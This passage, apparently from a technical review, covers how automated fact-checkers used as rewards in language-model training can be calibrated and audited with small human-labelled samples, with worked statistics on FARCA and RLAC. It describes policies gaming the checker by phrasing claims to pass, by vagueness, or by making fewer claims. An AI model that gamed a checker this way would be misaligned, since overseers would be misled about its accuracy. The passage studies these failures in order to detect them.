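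The teams agree most clearly that a checker's score alone is a poor measure of helpfulness. In the reproduction, FLAME lost most comparisons with an ordinary DPO model. Chen, Asai and colleagues and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues both found that answer quality fell when they rewarded only VeriScore's verdicts. Even with the relevance term, the reproduction's model won only about a third of its comparisons with the untrained model.

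The two papers disagree on how much accuracy improves. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by scoring both papers' trained Qwen3-8B models with the same checker, which would show whether the difference comes from the models or the measurements. People would still need to judge the answers, because the 50 claims per model in the reproduction's audit are too few to compare models, and neither Chen, Asai and colleagues nor *Only Say What You Know* reports a human check of the trained models' long answers.

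## Using a small number of human checks to correct and audit the reward

People can't check all of the roughly 720,000 claims in a large training run, but they can check a few hundred. The checker scores every training answer, and people label a random sample of claims without seeing its verdicts. Developers can use such labels before training to set the checker's threshold, during training to test the checker on the policy's newest answers, and after training to judge the final model.

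The errors that labellers can find depend on what they read. Labellers who see only the passages that the checker retrieved can correct the judging model's mistakes, but they will miss a failed search. If they can also search for themselves, they may find a page that names the lighthouse's designer, or discover that the page giving its height is wrong.

### Setting the threshold before training

Automatic judges can differ widely in how strictly they decide whether a citation is supported. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, had five judges check the same citations from four open models' answers about scientific papers. The most lenient judge marked as few as 3 per cent of citations as unsupported, and the strictest marked 14 to 18 per cent. Three of the judges also checked a shared sample of 300 sentences. When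 one of them rejected a citation, another accepted it 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

A majority vote of the judges wouldn't show which citations are bad, because the combined threshold isn't tied to the truth either. Goo and colleagues therefore tested the judges against *gold labels*, human verdicts that a study treats as correct. On 208 labelled pairs from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, one judge accepted 90 per cent of the supported claims and rejected 54 per cent of the unsupported ones. Another accepted only 25 per cent of the supported claims but rejected 97 per cent of the unsupported ones. Yet they ranked claims about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90. Much of their disagreement on these claims came from their thresholds, which developers can reset if they have human labels.

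The researchers set the threshold by a method called *split conformal calibration*. They take $n$ claims that people marked as unsupported, sort the checker's scores for them from lowest to highest, and use the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold. With 99 unsupported claims and $\alpha = 0.10$, that is the 90th lowest score. If the checker rejects every claim that scores no higher, it will catch at least 90 per cent of new unsupported claims on average. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided the new claims resemble the labelled ones.

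That condition can easily fail. Goo and colleagues first calibrated the threshold on unsupported pairs made by matching text with the wrong passage from the same paper. These were easy to reject, with an average score of 0.20. The unsupported claims in SciFact were harder, averaging 0.50. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of the easy pairs caught only 37 per cent of the SciFact claims. Recalibrating on the harder kind restores the guarantee, but the checker then also rejects more good citations.

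A policy in training could cause the same problem, because the threshold comes from the policy's early mistakes and the policy may learn to make mistakes that are harder to spot. Goo and colleagues leave agents trained against the checker to future work.

Developers still need human labels when they use a type of checker that worked elsewhere, because checkers of the same type can perform differently on the same data. On the long-answer dataset where one entailment classifier did no better than guessing, Ding and colleagues found that another, trained on different data, reached an AUROC of 0.72.

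### Testing the checker on the newest answers

During training, developers see the share of claims that the checker accepts, $q$, and want to know the share that are actually supported, $p$. The accepted claims are the supported ones that the checker doesn't wrongly reject, plus the unsupported ones that it wrongly accepts:

$$q = p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}.$$

Solving for $p$ gives

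$$p = \frac{q - \mathrm{FPR}}{1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}}.$$

If the checker accepts 60 per cent of claims, with a false positive rate of 0.05 and a false negative rate of 0.30, the true share of correct claims is 0.55/0.65, or about 85 per cent. The checker underestimates this share by about 25 points because it rejects many correct claims and accepts few incorrect ones.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and shows that it stays accurate when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. The correction therefore still works if a policy only learns to make more supported claims, but a policy that learns to word its claims differently may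 change the error rates.

In the next example, a developer measures the error rates on the starting policy's answers and keeps using them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the checker accepts | 40% | 60% |
| False positive rate on these answers | 5% | 25% |
| False negative rate on these answers | 30% | 10% |
| Estimate using the old error rates | 54% | 85% |
| Claims actually supported | 54% | 54% |

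The policy has learned to phrase both its good and bad claims in ways the checker accepts, but its answers are no better supported than before. The acceptance rate shows a false gain of 20 points, and the correction increases that gain to 31. As Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, this happens because the correction divides by $1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$. The weaker the checker, the more the correction magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

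Fiedler also tested whether a judge's error rates carry over from one model to another, and found that they can depend heavily on which model wrote the answers. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam-style questions. In mathematics, the denominator was similar for both models' answers. In biology, it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen with one judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 with the other. Using one model's error rates for both could therefore make the better model look clearly worse. The test compared two separate models rather than one model before and after training, and the answers were not long.

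In a more extreme case from the citation study, the judge that accepted only 25 per cent of supported claims on SciFact accepted at least 82 per cent of the citations in the models' answers. Using its SciFact error rates, the formula gives a share of supported citations of at least (0.82 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.03 − 0.75), or 359 per cent, which is impossible. The judge's error rates on the models' citations must therefore have been very different from those on SciFact, and without human labels for those citations nobody can tell which of the five judges came closest.

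The labels therefore have to come from the policy's newest answers. At each checkpoint, people can label a new random sample to measure the share of supported claims directly and find the checker's current error rates. If the checker's scores have risen but the human-labeled share of supported claims hasn't, developers can stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint, or repair the checker before continuing.

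### How many claims to label

For a simple random sample of $n$ claims, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It is largest when half the claims are supported. To keep it within five points in that case, people need to label

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

claims. The number barely depends on whether the policy wrote ten thousand claims or a million. At the price Min and colleagues paid, 385 claims would cost about $40 to $60, so a developer could easily afford a sample at every checkpoint. If 85 per cent of claims are supported, 196 are enough.

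Comparing two checkpoints takes more labels. With 385 claims from each, the margin on the difference is about seven points. Measuring the false positive rate also takes more labels, because only unsupported claims count towards it. If 85 per cent of the 385 claims are supported, only about 58 are unsupported, and a false positive rate of 25 per cent would have a margin of 11 points. As the policy improves, a smaller share of its claims are unsupported, so people must read more claims to find the same number of mistakes.

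All these figures hold only if each claim gives separate information, but claims from the same answer are often true or false together. The policy may be much more accurate on some subjects than others, or one bad source may affect several claims. Splitting answers into claims makes this worse. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a splitter could turn one sentence about the entertainer Aaron Kwok into seven claims, including that he is a singer, a Hong Kong singer and a renowned Hong Kong singer. If he were not a singer, all three would be false.

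Survey statisticians allow for correlation between claims from the same answer by dividing the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of claims taken from each answer and $\rho$ is the correlation. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1.

| How people choose 385 claims | Equivalent independent claims | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 385 answers | 385 | 5.0 points |
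| 5 from each of 77 answers | 275 | 5.9 points |
| About 43 from each of 9 answers | 74 | 11.4 points |

Checking one claim per answer gives the most information per label, but people then have to read a new answer for each claim. Checking a few claims from each of many answers may be the best use of their time.

These margins cover only sampling error. Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth and assume people have already resolved any disagreements. Two people may disagree about a fifth or more of the claims in long answers, so a second opinion on disputed claims may improve the estimate more than a larger sample.

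### Judging the final model

For the final model, developers could use the labelled sample alone and ignore the checker. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, combines the labels with the checker's verdicts on all the other claims:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (f_j - y_j).$$

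Here $f$ is 1 if the checker accepts a claim, and $y$ is 1 if people find it supported. The first term is the checker's acceptance rate on the $N$ unlabelled claims. The second, called the *rectifier*, is the checker's acceptance rate on the $n$ labelled claims minus the share that people find supported. If the checker accepts 60 per cent of both sets and people find 85 per cent of the labelled set supported, the rectifier is −0.25 and the estimate is 85 per cent.

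The method makes no assumptions about how the checker works, but its basic form requires both sets of claims to come from the same source. Compared with using the labels alone, a good checker makes the estimate more precise, but a poor one can make it less precise. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), addresses this by adjusting how much the checker's verdicts count. The table gives the margins of error for 385 independent labels and a very large unlabelled set, when 85 per cent of claims are supported.

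| Method | Checker with FPR 5%, FNR 30% | Checker with FPR 5%, FNR 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Correction formula, error rates from the same labels | 6.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| *PPI++* | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |

With the weaker checker, the correction formula gives almost twice the margin of error of the human labels alone. The formula's main attraction is that developers can reuse old error rates without labelling new claims, but this is unsafe when the policy has changed. Even *PPI++* gains little from the weaker checker, about as much as labelling 30 per cent more claims would. With the accurate checker, using *PPI++* is equivalent to having about three times as many labels.

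To compare the trained model with the one it started from, developers need human labels on answers from both. Otherwise, a change in the checker's errors could look like a change in the model.

### Using more than one checker

Human-checked samples can show that a reward has gone wrong, but other safeguards may make this less likely. The simplest is to evaluate the policy with a checker that wasn't used in training. If the policy has learned one judging model's quirks, it then loses some of its apparent gain. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different judging models for training and evaluation, but used versions of VeriScore for both. A better test would also change the splitter and the source of evidence.

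Developers also have to avoid using the second checker to guide their decisions. If they repeatedly choose the checkpoint or reward weights that score best on it, they select for its mistakes as well. When the two checkers disagree, people still have to find out which is right.

Several judges can also vote on each training claim. Suppose three judges each accept 10 per cent of unsupported claims and reject 20 per cent of supported ones, and their errors are independent. A majority vote lowers the false positive rate to 2.8 per cent and the false negative rate to 10.4 per cent. Requiring all three to accept a claim lowers the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent but raises the false negative rate to 48.8 per cent.

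Real judges' errors are not independent. If all three tend to accept vague claims, the policy can still earn reward by being vague, and the judges' agreement will make the mistake harder to notice. Their disagreements are more useful, because people can check the disputed claims first. Those claims are harder than average, so developers need a separate random sample to estimate overall accuracy.

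### Giving less weight to doubtful verdicts

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, keep a single checker but reduce the influence of verdicts that don't seem to depend on the evidence. For each claim, the checker gives a score $h$ between 0 and 1, which they convert to $r = 2h - 1$. They then remove the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and score the claim again. If $\Delta$ is the change in $r$, the verdict's weight is

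$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - 0.16}{0.2}\right).$$

The value 0.16 is the median change in a sample of training data. The next table applies the formula to invented scores for the lighthouse answer, with one vague claim added.

| Claim | Score | Score without the key sentence | Weight | Weighted score $w \times r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed in 1871 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 1.00 | +0.94 |
| 31 metres high (false) | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.00 | +0.92 |
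| It guided ships for generations | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.26 |
| James Orr designed it | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.31 | −0.29 |

The weight greatly reduces the reward for the vague claim and the penalty for the designer's name. But the false height gets full weight because the verdict depends on a page, even though that page is wrong. The method can also underrate good claims. If two sentences both give the date 1871, removing one barely changes the score, so the better-documented claim gets a lower weight.

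FARCA also changes how training assigns credit. The method traces each claim to the tokens that express it and replaces the answer's advantage $A$ for those tokens with

$$(1-w)A + w\,r\,|A|.$$

A well-supported claim in a poor answer can therefore become more likely while the rest of the answer becomes less likely.

In a pilot study, Xie and colleagues compared three checkers with human labels on reasoning about 100 questions. All three were more accurate on claims with a larger $\Delta$. The researchers then trained two small models. The table shows the average score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four tests of factual accuracy, calculated from the published results.

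| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers and format | 23.2 |
| FARCA with every weight set to 1 | 24.4 |
| FARCA | 25.4 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct final answers. The reliability weights added about one point, which could be partly chance. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, averaging 13.5 before training, 18.0 with GRPO and 20.6 with FARCA. GPT-4o judged the results and a different model checked claims during training, so the policy's scores did not come from the checker it trained against. However, the training data were mathematics problems and short questions with known answers, and the checker read the model's reasoning rather than a long answer.

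The human labels in the pilot were for claims written by a model that had not trained against the checker. A policy that does train against it might learn to write claims that closely match a single sentence, which would give them a high weight whether or not they were useful. Checking whether a large $\Delta$ still indicates a reliable verdict would require repeating the pilot on the trained policy's claims.

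### Training a critic to find the weakest claim

RLAC, short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, trains a second model along with the policy. For biographies, each round works as follows:

1. The policy writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic reads each one and picks out a claim that it thinks is wrong, naming the sentence that contains it. It makes four such proposals per biography.
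3. An external validator confirms that the sentence really makes the claim, so the critic can't invent an error. It then uses FActScore's method to check the claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim fails, the critic is rewarded and the biography becomes a rejected example for DPO. If the claim passes, the biography becomes a chosen example.

Before training, the critic flagged a statement that Amina Wadud is a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. After training, it flagged the claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, and gave the location as a church hall.

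The table compares RLAC with FactTune, which checks every claim, on eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| FactTune | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC reached slightly higher precision than FactTune with less than a fifth of the checks. The test covered only 50 people, so the reduction in checks is clearer than the difference in precision. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, three runs of each method averaged 83.1 per cent for RLAC and 79.3 per cent for FactTune.

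Wu and colleagues also tested what happens if the critic stops learning. On Qwen3-4B, precision was about the same with a fixed critic (82.5 per cent) as with a trained one (81.7 per cent), but the policy made only 17.8 correct claims per biography instead of 21.6. It had learned to avoid claims the fixed critic would mark as wrong, partly by making fewer claims overall. A critic that keeps learning can adapt as the policy's mistakes change.

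The validator, however, stays fixed, and the critic learns to find claims that the validator rejects. These could include true claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, such as the lighthouse designer's name. The critic also gets no reward for pointing out a false claim that the validator accepts. The method can therefore direct checks towards likely errors, but it can't correct the validator's mistakes.

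When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, precision fell slightly below its starting level. This confirms that RLAC needs a working validator, but it doesn't show what happens when a validator makes the same mistake every time. The main results couldn't reveal such a mistake, because FActScore was both the training validator and the final measure. People would have to label a random sample of the trained policy's claims to find the errors that both the critic and the validator miss. They could also review some of the critic's successful objections to see how often it was rewarded for attacking a true claim.
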